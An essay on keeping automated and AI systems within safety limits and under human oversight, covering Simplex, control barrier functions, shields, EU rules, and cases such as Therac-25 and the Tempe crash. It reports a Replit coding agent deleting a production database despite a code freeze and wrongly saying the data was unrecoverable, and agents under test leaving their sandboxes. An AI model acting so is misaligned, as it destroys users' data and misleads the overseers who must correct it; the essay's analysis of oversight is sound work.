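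The engineers could always assume a wet road, but the cap would then be about 12.9 m/s, making the vehicle more than a quarter slower on every dry day. They could instead measure the road's grip and adjust the cap, but then the vehicle's safety would depend on the grip sensor. The 40 m distance is also an input. If a neural network estimates it from camera images, the cap applies only to obstacles the network has detected.

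Two constraints can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues discuss an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted zone. If each limit has a separate backup, the aircraft may avoid the ground first and leave the zone in the process. This can happen even when each limit would hold on its own, if nobody has proved that both can hold together.

Tests can reveal a false assumption before an accident does. Buscemi and colleagues derive robustness checks from Article 15 of the AI Act, including controlled fault injection, in which testers deliberately break parts of a system under realistic conditions. This would probably have exposed the half-second delay, and also the wet-road problem if testers had thought to include a wet road.

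### Adjusting a command instead of replacing it

Simplex intervenes abruptly, since the untrusted controller has a free hand until the last moment and then the vehicle brakes as hard as it can. Control barrier functions allow a gentler intervention by limiting how fast the machine may approach the edge of safety. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed the approach with cars in view, and Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey the theory. A function h is a control barrier function if, in every state x the theory covers,

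sup over u in U of [L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) · u] ≥ −α(h(x)).

The symbols mean the following:

- x is the state of the machine, here its distance from the obstacle and its speed.
- u is a command, and U is the set of commands the machine can carry out.
- h(x) is the safety margin. It is positive inside the safe set, zero at the edge and negative outside.
- L_f h(x) is the rate at which the margin would change without any command.
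- L_g h(x) · u is the change in that rate which the command causes.
- α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. It sets how fast the margin may shrink.
- "sup" means the highest value that any available command can reach.

The machine must always have a command available that keeps the margin from shrinking faster than α allows. The margin may shrink quickly when the machine is far from the edge of the safe set, only slowly near the edge, and not at all at the edge. Ames and colleagues state the theorem that if a sufficiently smooth controller always picks such a command, the machine stays in the safe set.

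For the vehicle, h can be the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance, h = d − v²/10, leaving out the delay. The distance alone would be a poor choice, because braking does not change it at once. At 40 m and 18 m/s, the margin h is 7.6 m. The simplest α lets the margin shrink each second by at most its current size, so the limit here is 7.6 m/s. If the untrusted controller commands a constant speed, the margin would shrink at 18 m/s. Braking at about 2.9 m/s² brings that rate down to the limit. A Simplex monitor would have let the vehicle continue for another 0.4 seconds and then braked at the full 5 m/s².

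A small program called a safety filter makes this correction. At each step it takes the untrusted controller's command k(x) and searches for the closest command u that satisfies the inequality, by minimising ½‖u − k(x)‖². A command that is already safe goes through unchanged.

If noise or a modelling error pushes the machine slightly out of the safe set, h becomes negative and the inequality requires the margin to grow, so the filter steers the machine back. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a relaxed version of the original set. A warehouse robot may be acceptably safe a few centimetres over the line. This does not help the vehicle in the rain, where U itself is wrong, because the filter would order braking at 5 m/s² and the road would allow only half of that.

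### Shields for systems that learn

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties, so it would normally have to crash to learn that crashing is bad. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues avoid this with a "shield", a component that blocks unsafe actions during and after training.

One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Up to 1 litre flows out every second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in every second while the inlet valve is open. The tank must not overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. The learner's task is to save energy. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at 2 litres a second, with nothing flowing out, would bring the level to 99. It also keeps the valve open until the tank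 holds 4 litres, presumably because 3 litres may drain in the three seconds after the valve closes.

A program computes the shield, including these two thresholds, from a formal statement of the rule and a rough model of the tank. It treats the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move the model allows, and it finds every state from which the learner can avoid ever breaking the rule. The shield then permits an action only if it is certain to lead to another of these states. The game for the tank had 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. The shield leaves the learner as much freedom as possible, since it blocks an action only if, under the model, that action could lead to a violation.

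The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the learner choose and replace any unsafe choice. The second method works on a system that is already trained. But if the learner receives the reward for the replacement action during training, nothing discourages it from proposing the unsafe one. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that even if the learner is penalized instead, unsafe actions may remain in what it has learned. The shield must therefore stay in place after training, even if it seems to intervene rarely.

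All the experiments ran in simulation. A car learning to drive around a block was still crashing at the end of training when it had no shield. With one, it never crashed and learned faster. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without lowering the score. In the tank experiment, shielded and unshielded learners both found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it sooner. These results are encouraging, but the *Seaquest* shield read the oxygen level directly from the simulator, while the learner saw only the screen. A shield in a real machine would have to rely on sensors.

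Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that it needs a model of the environment. They prove that the system can break the rule only after the environment has behaved in a way the model excluded. For example, if a pipe bursts and 5 litres a second flow out, the tank may run dry even though the shield is working correctly.

### Recent work on learned controllers

Simplex originally required engineers to verify the backup in advance, which rules out many good controllers. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that advance proof with checks while the system runs. In the general approach, as Hobbs and colleagues explain it, the backup produces a complete path to a safe state and the monitor checks it. If a new path fails the check, the machine follows the last one that passed. The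 main controller and the backup can therefore both be neural networks. In a case study with groups of F-16 aircraft, Mehmood and colleagues' method provably prevented collisions although the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

Later work has applied Simplex to learned controllers in particular systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) develops it for two systems that use deep learning and notes that engineers must design a new switching rule for each use case. A provider therefore cannot buy a finished safety layer and put it around any model.

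*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses backups that interrupt too often. The learned controller may operate only where the backup's certificate applies, so a narrow certificate leaves much of the controller's ability unused. Jäger and colleagues use several backup controllers, calculate the safe region for the current context while the robot runs, and switch between the backups to enlarge that region. Their mobile robot stayed safe when they injected faults and when it ran a controller that had learned by imitating recorded behaviour. They report that safety filters cause chattering (rapid small corrections). Hobbs and colleagues instead attribute chattering to switching, and say that filters remove it but require more computation. The difference probably comes from how people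 implement each method, and a buyer should not assume that either is smooth.

The neural network that estimates the distance to the obstacle remains the weak point. Running several copies does not help much because redundant learned components can share the same design faults, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out. If one copy misses a pedestrian in a dark coat, the others may well do the same. The paper applies Simplex to perception instead of control and has the learned and safety components cooperate. The safety component can help the learned one without weakening the guarantee, but information from the learned component can weaken it unless the safety component checks that information independently.

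### What the Machinery Regulation demands

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, goes further than recital 73 of the AI Act and sets binding safety requirements for machines in Annex III. Section 1.2.1 covers control systems with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour that work with some autonomy. These systems must not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe. The section also requires manufacturers to set the limits of safety functions in their risk assessment. It forbids the machine or its operator from changing settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

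Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, counts the rules on autonomy and self-evolving behaviour among the Regulation's central features. These rules come close to requiring a constraint the system cannot override, but they do not prescribe how to build one. Limiting a robot to a movement space is easy, with a fence or a separate monitor that cuts the power at the boundary. Limiting it to a "defined task" is harder, because a robot arm that is supposed to stack boxes can drop one on someone's foot without leaving its movement space.

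The Regulation also limits remote supervisors of autonomous mobile machinery to starting a machine, stopping it or moving it to a safe position. The machine must be unable to operate when the supervisory function is inactive, and its control system must perform the safety functions by itself even when the supervisor gives an order. A supervisor in a control room therefore cannot switch off a driverless forklift's obstacle detection, even by mistake.

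Braking must be safe under all the ground, load and speed conditions "allowed for". This wording leaves the assumption in the manufacturer's hands. If the manufacturer of the forklift allows for dry floors only, brakes that fail on a wet floor might still comply, and the warehouse would have to keep the floor dry. (Cars are outside the Regulation, so it would not cover the vehicle in the example.)

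The European Parliament's summary lists a compulsory third-party assessment for safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, although some provisions, such as those on the assessment bodies, already apply. DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page from Germany's statutory accident insurers, adds that manufacturers will have no transitional phase in which to choose between the old rules and the new ones. These duties will apply well before the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

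### Limits on software

Some high-risk AI systems only read and write data. An employer's recruiting agent, for example, might read applications, write to applicants, book interviews and pay for job advertisements. Hiring is a high-risk use under Annex III of the AI Act. No formula like the one for a vehicle's braking distance describes when the agent is about to treat someone unfairly, but the employer can still limit what the agent can do. Refusing a command also tends to be simpler in software than in a moving vehicle, because the refusal usually leaves everything as it was and no backup controller has to take over.

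The employer can enforce the agent's permissions outside the model by giving it a database account that can read applications but not delete them or record a rejection. The database then blocks any deletion, whatever the agent outputs, just as the hospital software could not discharge patients. However, permissions only control which operations an account can perform on which tables. An agent allowed to edit applications could blank out every field without deleting a record. Permissions also can't block invitations based on age while allowing those based on skills.

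An allow-list names the actions or destinations that the agent may use and refuses everything else. It is safer than a list of forbidden ones, which fails whenever its author has overlooked something. If the agent may write only to addresses that applicants have registered, it cannot send their data to a stranger's address, but it can still send one applicant's medical details to another. A single broad entry can also defeat an allow-list. If the list permits a program that can run any other program, the agent can run anything.

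An employer can have the agent work in an isolated environment, often called a sandbox, on a copy of the data with no connection to the live system, so that its mistakes damage only the copy. This works only if the isolation software has no exploitable flaws and nobody has left a connection open. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents under test had left the environments meant to contain them. The sandbox also offers no protection once results are taken out of it, for example if an employee runs a script written by the agent on the live database. A fully isolated agent cannot send interview invitations, so isolation suits testing and preparation better than daily work.

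A spending limit is the constraint most like a speed cap. If the advertising platform refuses charges above €500 a month, the employer cannot lose more than that on advertisements, however badly the agent chooses them. The limit has to cover all agents together, since ten agents with €500 each can spend €5,000. It also has to count charges as they occur, because a platform that adds them up once an hour can let the agent overspend for up to an hour. Limits on the number of messages or on computing time work the same way. All of these limits restrict how much the agent does but do little to limit the harm in each action, since a single unjust rejection costs nothing to send.

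The employer can require a person to confirm rejections and other actions that the employer cannot undo. As long as the agent cannot confirm its own actions, someone will have approved every rejection that an applicant receives. Whether the overseer reads the application before approving the rejection depends on the overseer, not on the software.

### Therac-25

The case for keeping a safeguard separate from the system it protects against is old. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died as a result. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed what happened in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

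The Therac-25 could treat patients with an electron beam directly or fire a beam roughly a hundred times stronger at a metal target to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. Firing the strong beam without the target in place was extremely dangerous. The previous model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented this. In the Therac-25, the manufacturer left much of this protection to software.

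In Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator noticed that she had entered the wrong mode and corrected it within a few seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. One part of the program registered the correction and another did not, so the settings no longer matched. A different error caused the last accident, in Yakima, Washington. The program checked the turntable only when a one-byte counter was not zero. Instead of setting the counter to a fixed nonzero value, the program added one on each pass, so on every 256th pass the counter returned to zero and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong position.

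The error behind the Tyler accidents was also in the Therac-20's software, but there it only blew fuses and tripped breakers, because independent hardware interlocks prevented any overdose. The comparison is unusually clean, since much the same mistake was fatal on the Therac-25, which lacked those interlocks. A safeguard can still be software if it is independent of what it checks. A monitor on its own processor, with its own sensor on the turntable, could have caught both errors. The Therac-25's checks ran on the same computer as the functions they were supposed to check and relied on the same data.

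In its 1983 safety analysis, the manufacturer assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and did not include any remaining ones in the calculation. The analysis may have been correct for the machine it described. After the accidents, the manufacturer added hardware interlocks.

### The Replit database

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. According to the account he published as events unfolded, he had declared a code freeze and repeatedly instructed the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent then deleted the live production database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Its messages also stated that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable.

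The code freeze was only an instruction in the text the model received, and the agent still had permission to delete the live database, so there was no constraint for it to override. The agent's wrong message about recovery also mattered, because a person who relies only on the agent to learn what can be undone may give up on a remedy that works.

Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, and that it was working on a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it touch their code. Both measures enforce the limit through the environment instead of through instructions to the agent. The separation protects production data while the agent is developing an application. Once the user deploys the application, the agent's code runs on the production database with whatever rights the application has.

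## Stopping, correcting and overruling a running system

Constraints cover only actions that someone has foreseen and can state exactly. For everything else, the AI Act relies on a human overseer. Under Article 14(4), the overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, intervene in the system's operation, and stop it. The Act doesn't define these terms, but they are different powers, and each requires different design features.

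### Five different powers

Suppose the emergency department's software ranks patients and also assigns beds. One evening it ranks a man with chest pain ninth.

| Power | What the nurse does | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard | She sees the man next, although the list still shows him ninth | An output that has no effect until a person acts on it |
| Override | She moves him to first place, and all staff see the new order | A way to enter her decision, which later outputs cannot undo |
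| Reverse | She takes back a bed that the software has already given to someone with a sprained wrist | A record of what the software changed, and an effect that someone can still undo |
| Intervene | She finds that one heart monitor has frozen and excludes its readings while the software goes on ranking | Controls that change how the software works while it runs |
| Stop | She halts the software | A safe state in which it can halt |

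Disregarding an output is the weakest of these powers because it changes nothing for anyone else. A colleague who comes on shift ten minutes later will still see the man in ninth place. An override also changes the list the colleague sees, provided the software keeps it. If the software recalculates the list every minute and moves the man back down, the nurse's decision lasts a minute at most.

Designers can easily overestimate the power to reverse a system's decision, because correcting the record may not undo the decision's effects. Cancelling a bed assignment does no harm if the porter has not arrived yet. But if an employer's software sends a rejection by mistake on Monday and the employer withdraws it on Thursday, the applicant may already have taken another job.

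The European Commission's text of Article 14 lists the powers over an output separately from the powers over the system's operation, which is useful in practice. A nurse can override a single bad ranking, but a frozen monitor will keep producing bad rankings, perhaps faster than the nurse can correct them. Sometimes, such as after a train crash, the best choice may be not to use the system at all, which the Act also allows.

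### A safe state to stop in

The effect of a stop button depends on the state it leaves things in. If a nurse switches off a ventilator whose software is malfunctioning, the patient gets no air. The safe state for a ventilator is probably a fixed rate of breaths from a simple backup circuit, with an alarm, until someone brings another machine or a hand-operated bag.

An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so disconnecting the autopilot leaves the pilots to fly it. That is fine if they know the speed and height and what the autopilot was doing, but much more dangerous if the aircraft is already close to stalling when they take over.

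Stopping a system can also do harm when it has no moving parts. Suppose a company halts a payment run after 3,100 of 5,000 salaries. The other 1,900 employees have not been paid, and the company may not know whether the last payment went through. If someone restarts the run from the beginning, 3,100 people get paid twice. The designer can prevent this with software that completes each payment or cancels it entirely, logs each one, and resumes after the last completed entry.

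A designer therefore has to find a safe state for every phase of operation. A driverless car can stop safely at the roadside but not on a level crossing. The system must also be able to reach the safe state from wherever it is when someone presses the stop button, much as the Simplex monitor keeps a machine in states from which its backup can still recover it. The route to the safe state cannot depend on the part that is failing. A ventilator's backup mode is useless if it runs on the processor that has just crashed. The safe state also has to last until someone takes over, so the provider should tell the deployer how long that is. A ventilator on battery power may be safe for half an hour, while a ranking system may stay halted safely for as long as the staff can do the work on paper.

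Similarly, the guide on human oversight from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) calls for a mechanism that deactivates the system immediately, whatever its level of autonomy, and also mentions a business continuity plan that lets the process recover. The mechanism needs such a plan because patients keep arriving after the software is switched off. For a ventilator, though, immediate deactivation would have to mean an immediate switch to the backup circuit.

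### Intervening in time

An overseer can prevent a harm only if there is time. Four things have to happen first, so the condition is

t_notice + t_decide + t_act + t_respond < t_harm.

The last term on the left is the time the system takes to respond, such as the time a car needs to brake. The term on the right, t_harm, is the time from when a person could first notice that something is wrong to when the harm occurs.

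Suppose an infusion pump starts to run ten times too fast and will injure the patient in ten minutes. A nurse passes the bed every fifteen minutes and needs one minute to decide and to stop the pump. On average she arrives seven and a half minutes after the fault, in time to prevent the injury. But if she left just before the fault, she returns five minutes after the injury. An alarm that reaches her within thirty seconds solves the problem, even though she decides and acts no faster. Noticing is often the longest of the four steps, and it varies the most.

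Driving researchers have measured much of this sum. They usually let a car drive itself in a simulator, signal the driver to take over, and record the time until the driver steers, brakes or presses a button. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 such studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. The mean take-over time was about 2.7 seconds, but the means for individual experimental conditions ranged from under one second to almost twenty.

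According to *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, drivers took over sooner on average when the situation was urgent, when they had already been through a take-over in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or a vibration instead of only on a screen. They took longer if they were holding a device or doing something else that needed their eyes. Age had no consistent effect. The mean and the spread of take-over times were highly correlated, so conditions that slow drivers on average also tend to make their take-over times less predictable.

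That correlation matters for design, because a manufacturer that allows drivers only the mean take-over time will find that many of them are too slow. In their slides *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020), who worked on the analysis, point out that individual times could have been much longer than the means it used, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. They add that participants knew they were in an experiment, and that the analysis covered how quickly drivers took over but not how well. A driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds may not yet have worked out what is on the road. Measured take-over times are therefore closer to a best case than to what a manufacturer can count on.

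### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018 a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and from a camera pointed at the operator.

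| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
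| 1.2 | Registers an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to plan a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer |

The car detected the pedestrian early but did not predict where she was going. Whenever the software changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, often a stationary one. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

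As for the time condition, the operator had a little over four seconds after the radar detected the pedestrian to notice her, decide and brake. The car was roughly 107 metres away at detection, travelling at about 45 mph, or 20 m/s. The police determined that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g, about 9 m/s², so it needed some 22 metres to stop. That left 85 metres before the operator had to brake to stop in time. NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

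When the software registered an emergency, only about 22 metres remained. Braking alone would have taken nearly all of that distance, so even an operator who reacted unusually fast could not have stopped the car in time. Yet Uber's design treated her as the main protection in this situation. Uber had the system suppress braking for a second because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car gave her no signal to do so. It alerted her only 0.2 seconds before impact. She could have prevented the crash only by noticing the pedestrian without any help from the car.

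The one-second suppression may have made less difference than the late recognition of the danger. The software could increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² each second, up to a maximum of 7 m/s². At that rate the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach their maximum, and only 1.2 seconds remained. Within these limits, braking at once would have lowered the impact speed by only a few miles per hour. NTSB also criticised the system for not being designed to brake hard when that would only make an unavoidable crash less severe.

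The car, a Volvo XC90, had its own factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo explained that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and that the brake module could not assign priority between commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own systems active, varying the pedestrian's movements in 20 ways. The car missed her in 17 simulations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These results deserve some caution because they come from the manufacturer and assume ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a track with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

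Volvo's braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact, too late for most people to react. An independent automatic brake meets the part of the time condition that a human overseer cannot. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left the Volvo systems on, which suggests the conflict between Uber's system and Volvo's had never been a strong reason to turn Volvo's off.

While the car was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. But it also called long visual distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that sets in when a machine rarely needs intervention. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber could have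 checked on its operators through the cameras in its cars but rarely did, and it had stopped assigning a second operator to ride along. The NTSB listed Uber's weak supervision and risk assessment as contributing factors.

### Limits that bind the person too

Volvo's emergency brake would have acted because the operator did not. Some systems go further and block what a person is actively trying to do. The best-known example is flight-envelope protection in airliners, which keeps an aircraft within the speeds, angles and forces it can withstand.

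Airbus uses hard limits on its fly-by-wire aircraft. In normal operation, if a pilot pulls the stick all the way back, the computers raise the nose only as far as the aircraft can go without stalling. They also prevent a bank steeper than 67 degrees or a load above 2.5 g, whatever the pilot does. Boeing chose soft limits for the 777. The controls resist more strongly as the pilot approaches a limit, but the pilot can exceed it by applying more force.

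Supporters of hard limits can appeal to the time condition, because a hard limit spares the operator a difficult judgement when only a few seconds are available. If an aircraft has such a limit, a pilot who hears a ground-proximity warning can pull back fully at once and get the steepest climb the aircraft can safely deliver. Without it, the pilot has to judge how close the aircraft is to a stall while the ground approaches, and a frightened person may well pull back too far.

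The case for soft limits is that designers do not foresee everything. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine over the Pacific, rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet. The crew pulled out at around 5 g, twice what an Airbus would permit. The aircraft was badly damaged but landed. Defenders of hard limits can reasonably reply that a limit on the bank angle might have prevented the roll.

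A stronger argument is that a hard limit is only as reliable as its sensor data. In 2008 false readings of the angle of attack made the computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 push the nose down twice in cruise, as if the aircraft were about to stall. At first the captain's pull on the stick had no effect, and more than a hundred people were injured. Airbus's computers therefore relax the limits when they detect that important readings disagree, but this leaves the pilots unprotected in an already confusing situation. The crew of Air France 447 stalled their aircraft under those conditions in 2009, and all 228 people on board died. Both makers' aircraft have very good safety records, so accident statistics are unlikely to settle the argument.

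The AI Act also leaves open whether the constraints should bind the overseer. Recital 73 bars only the system from overriding them, and Article 14(4) grants the overseer her powers "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can set limits that bind her too. This seems right if no one could ever have a good reason to exceed the limit, as with an interlock that stops a radiation machine from firing its strong beam without the target in place. A soft limit, which the clinician can override, is better for the dose cap on an infusion pump, because an unusual patient may need more and the clinician may have information that the pump lacks. The override could perhaps require confirmation from a second clinician.

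### Agents that act faster than people read

The time condition is harder to meet with AI agents than with cars. A driver watches one road, while a person overseeing an agent may have to follow many searches, messages and record changes a minute. Suppose an employer's recruiting agent takes 20 actions a minute and its overseer needs 15 seconds to judge each one. She can judge only four of them, and there are three main ways to deal with the other sixteen.

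The employer can require the overseer to approve each action before the agent takes it. The agent waits for her decision, so she always has enough time to stop a harmful action. But this slows the agent from twenty actions a minute to four, and she has to make 240 judgements an hour, nearly all of them dull.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Their position paper draws on a good deal of earlier research but reports no new experiment. They argue that oversight is difficult partly because users must get a task done while also checking the agent that does it. Users have to check plans, tool calls and exchanges between components, which can arrive faster than anyone can review them. The paper cites research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's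 plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose adding deliberate friction, providing displays that help people regain an overview, and rotating overseers.

Alternatively, the agent can run freely while the overseer watches and interrupts. This limits harm that builds up over many actions. If the agent sends 20 unjustified rejections a minute and the overseer needs five minutes to notice and stop it, 100 of the 1,000 applicants on the list get a rejection. In general, the number of harmful actions is the agent's rate multiplied by the overseer's total reaction time. Interruption is useless against a single fast action that no one can undo, since an agent can delete a database before the command appears on the overseer's screen.

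A delay can help. If the mail server holds every rejection for ten minutes before sending it, the overseer who needs five minutes can still catch them all. The employer has lengthened t_harm instead of making the overseer faster. A delay is much easier to add to software than to a moving car, yet the debate about overseeing agents seldom mentions it.

The remaining approach is to set limits in advance, such as permissions, an isolated environment or a cap on messages. These take effect without waiting for a person to react. A limit can also trigger human review, for example by pausing the agent when it tries to reject more than thirty applicants in an hour.

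### How often users approve and interrupt

Few figures have been published on what users do when a system asks for their approval. One comes from *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), in which Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure alone does not prove that users were careless. Judging whether their approval was an effective check would require knowing how many of the bad requests they refused.

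Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how users' habits change with experience. New users let the agent run without asking for approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of the agent's work between user messages), compared with 5% for new users.

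The most natural reading is that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That could be a sensible way to divide their attention, but it could also mean that they interrupt mainly when the agent is heading in an unhelpful direction and miss the rarer step that does damage. The figures fit both explanations, and they come from one company's data on its own product. Most of the users were presumably programmers, who can usually restore an earlier version of their code, whereas an overseer of a hiring or benefits system often has no earlier version to return to.

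### Does Article 14(4) assume too much?

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that Article 14(4) rests on two assumptions that are hard to satisfy for agents: that overseers can follow the system's behaviour in real time, and that it is technically feasible to halt the system or reverse what it has done. Agents may act too quickly and in too many places for overseers to follow, especially when several agents interact. Reversing an agent's actions requires a clearly defined safe state to return to, which may not exist once the agent has taken an irreversible step. They add that a kill switch requires someone to specify in advance which events should trigger it, and an agent in a novel situation may cause a kind of problem that nobody listed.

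The point about irreversible steps is strong. The point about kill switches holds for automatic switches but less well for a button that a person presses, because a person can respond to a problem that nobody listed in advance, if they notice it in time. Gardhouse and colleagues also claim that the Act does not oblige deployers to carry out the oversight measures that providers specify. This seems overstated, because deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, and Article 13 requires those instructions to describe the measures.

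One reply is that overseers can do much of their work before the agent acts. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, accept that real-time review fails for agents. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for the head of a research group. She might as well write the replies herself if she has to approve each one, but if she looks only at monthly totals, she will miss what matters to her, such as whether unpublished work stays confidential.

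Instead, she sets out rules, values and conditions for escalation before the agent starts. The agent works within them and refers certain cases back to her, perhaps anything about an unpublished manuscript. Afterwards she reads the logs and the agent's reasons, then revises the rules for the next round. Baum and colleagues say this counts as real oversight only if the technology lets her express her reasons in a form the agent can use, compare the agent's actions with those reasons, and make her revisions take effect. If an agent cannot meet these requirements, they advise postponing its deployment. They leave open whether deploying it anyway would also breach Article 14.

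This is a good account of how to oversee an agent that takes thousands of small steps, but it may not satisfy Article 14(4), which requires that overseers be able to override an output "in any particular situation" and to stop the system. Rules written in advance do not give anyone that ability while the system is running, and Baum and colleagues present them as a complement to live intervention. Rules also share the weakness that Gardhouse and colleagues see in kill switches, which is that somebody has to anticipate the trouble. In one of Baum and colleagues' examples, the agent declines so many meetings that a student loses her supervision without anyone noticing. The group leader can correct the rule once she sees the pattern in the logs, but she cannot give the student back the time already lost.

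The two positions can be partly reconciled. Most steps an agent takes are easy to undo, so setting limits in advance and reviewing the logs later may be enough for those. The employer can require approval only for the few steps that nobody can undo, which also keeps the number of requests low enough for someone to read them. This arrangement does not cover steps that look harmless but are not. If an agent's tools make many such steps possible, the objection from Gardhouse and colleagues stands, and the provider may be unable to claim honestly that people can oversee the agent effectively.

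### What the draft standard and the Spanish guide imply

DIN's table of contents for the draft standard prEN 18229-3 lists the subclause on selecting and documenting measures between those on reaction time and on the infeasibility of real-time intervention. This order suggests that a provider would have to work out, for each risk scenario, how much time an overseer has and how much she needs. On that reading, Uber would have had to document that its operator had no usable time left once the software registered an emergency.

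If no person can react fast enough to control a risk, the provider presumably cannot count human reaction as the control for it, and would need an automatic brake, a delay or a limit set in advance. The draft treats infeasibility as part of risk management, so infeasibility looks more like a finding the provider must deal with than an excuse for leaving out oversight. The headings alone do not confirm this reading.

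The Spanish guide is more definite, though it is not binding. In the version of 10 December 2025, AESIA distinguishes two levels of autonomy. In the first, a person validates each action before it takes effect. In the second, the system acts alone, and a person reviews its actions afterwards and can reverse them. (AESIA calls the second "human-on-the-loop", a term other writers use for live supervision.) For high-risk uses, AESIA usually recommends that a person validate every action, even if the volume is high. It advises against relying on later review because the effects on people's rights may be hard to reverse. The draft standard, by contrast, lists retrospective review as one of its three categories of measures, so it seems to allow such review for at least some risks.

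AESIA leaves the choice of level to the deployer and asks the provider to build the mechanisms for it. The system should record what it proposed or did and what the person decided. The guide also suggests a "forced error" mode that makes deliberate mistakes to test whether users notice them. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, since a deliberate mistake in live use could lead to a real one.

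Its advice on validation suits decisions that can wait. In one of its two examples, software proposes how much financial aid a family should receive, and an official can reasonably examine each case before any money moves. In the other, a smart insulin pump's software proposes the next dose, and a doctor validates or adjusts it based on the patient's blood values before the patient fills the pump and takes the dose.

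That arrangement works for a few doses a day. But some insulin pumps already adjust their own rate about every five minutes, or about 288 times a day. No doctor can validate every adjustment, and a patient whose blood sugar is falling cannot wait for the doctor to answer. The doctor can still set the maximum dose in advance and review the record at the next appointment. Between appointments, only the patient is close enough to intervene, and a sleeping patient needs an alarm loud enough to wake them while there is still time to eat something.

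## What it means for oversight to be effective, and how to measure it

Suppose an official has to click "approve" before software can refuse anyone housing benefit. If she approves every refusal without opening the files, applicants get the same results they would have got without her.

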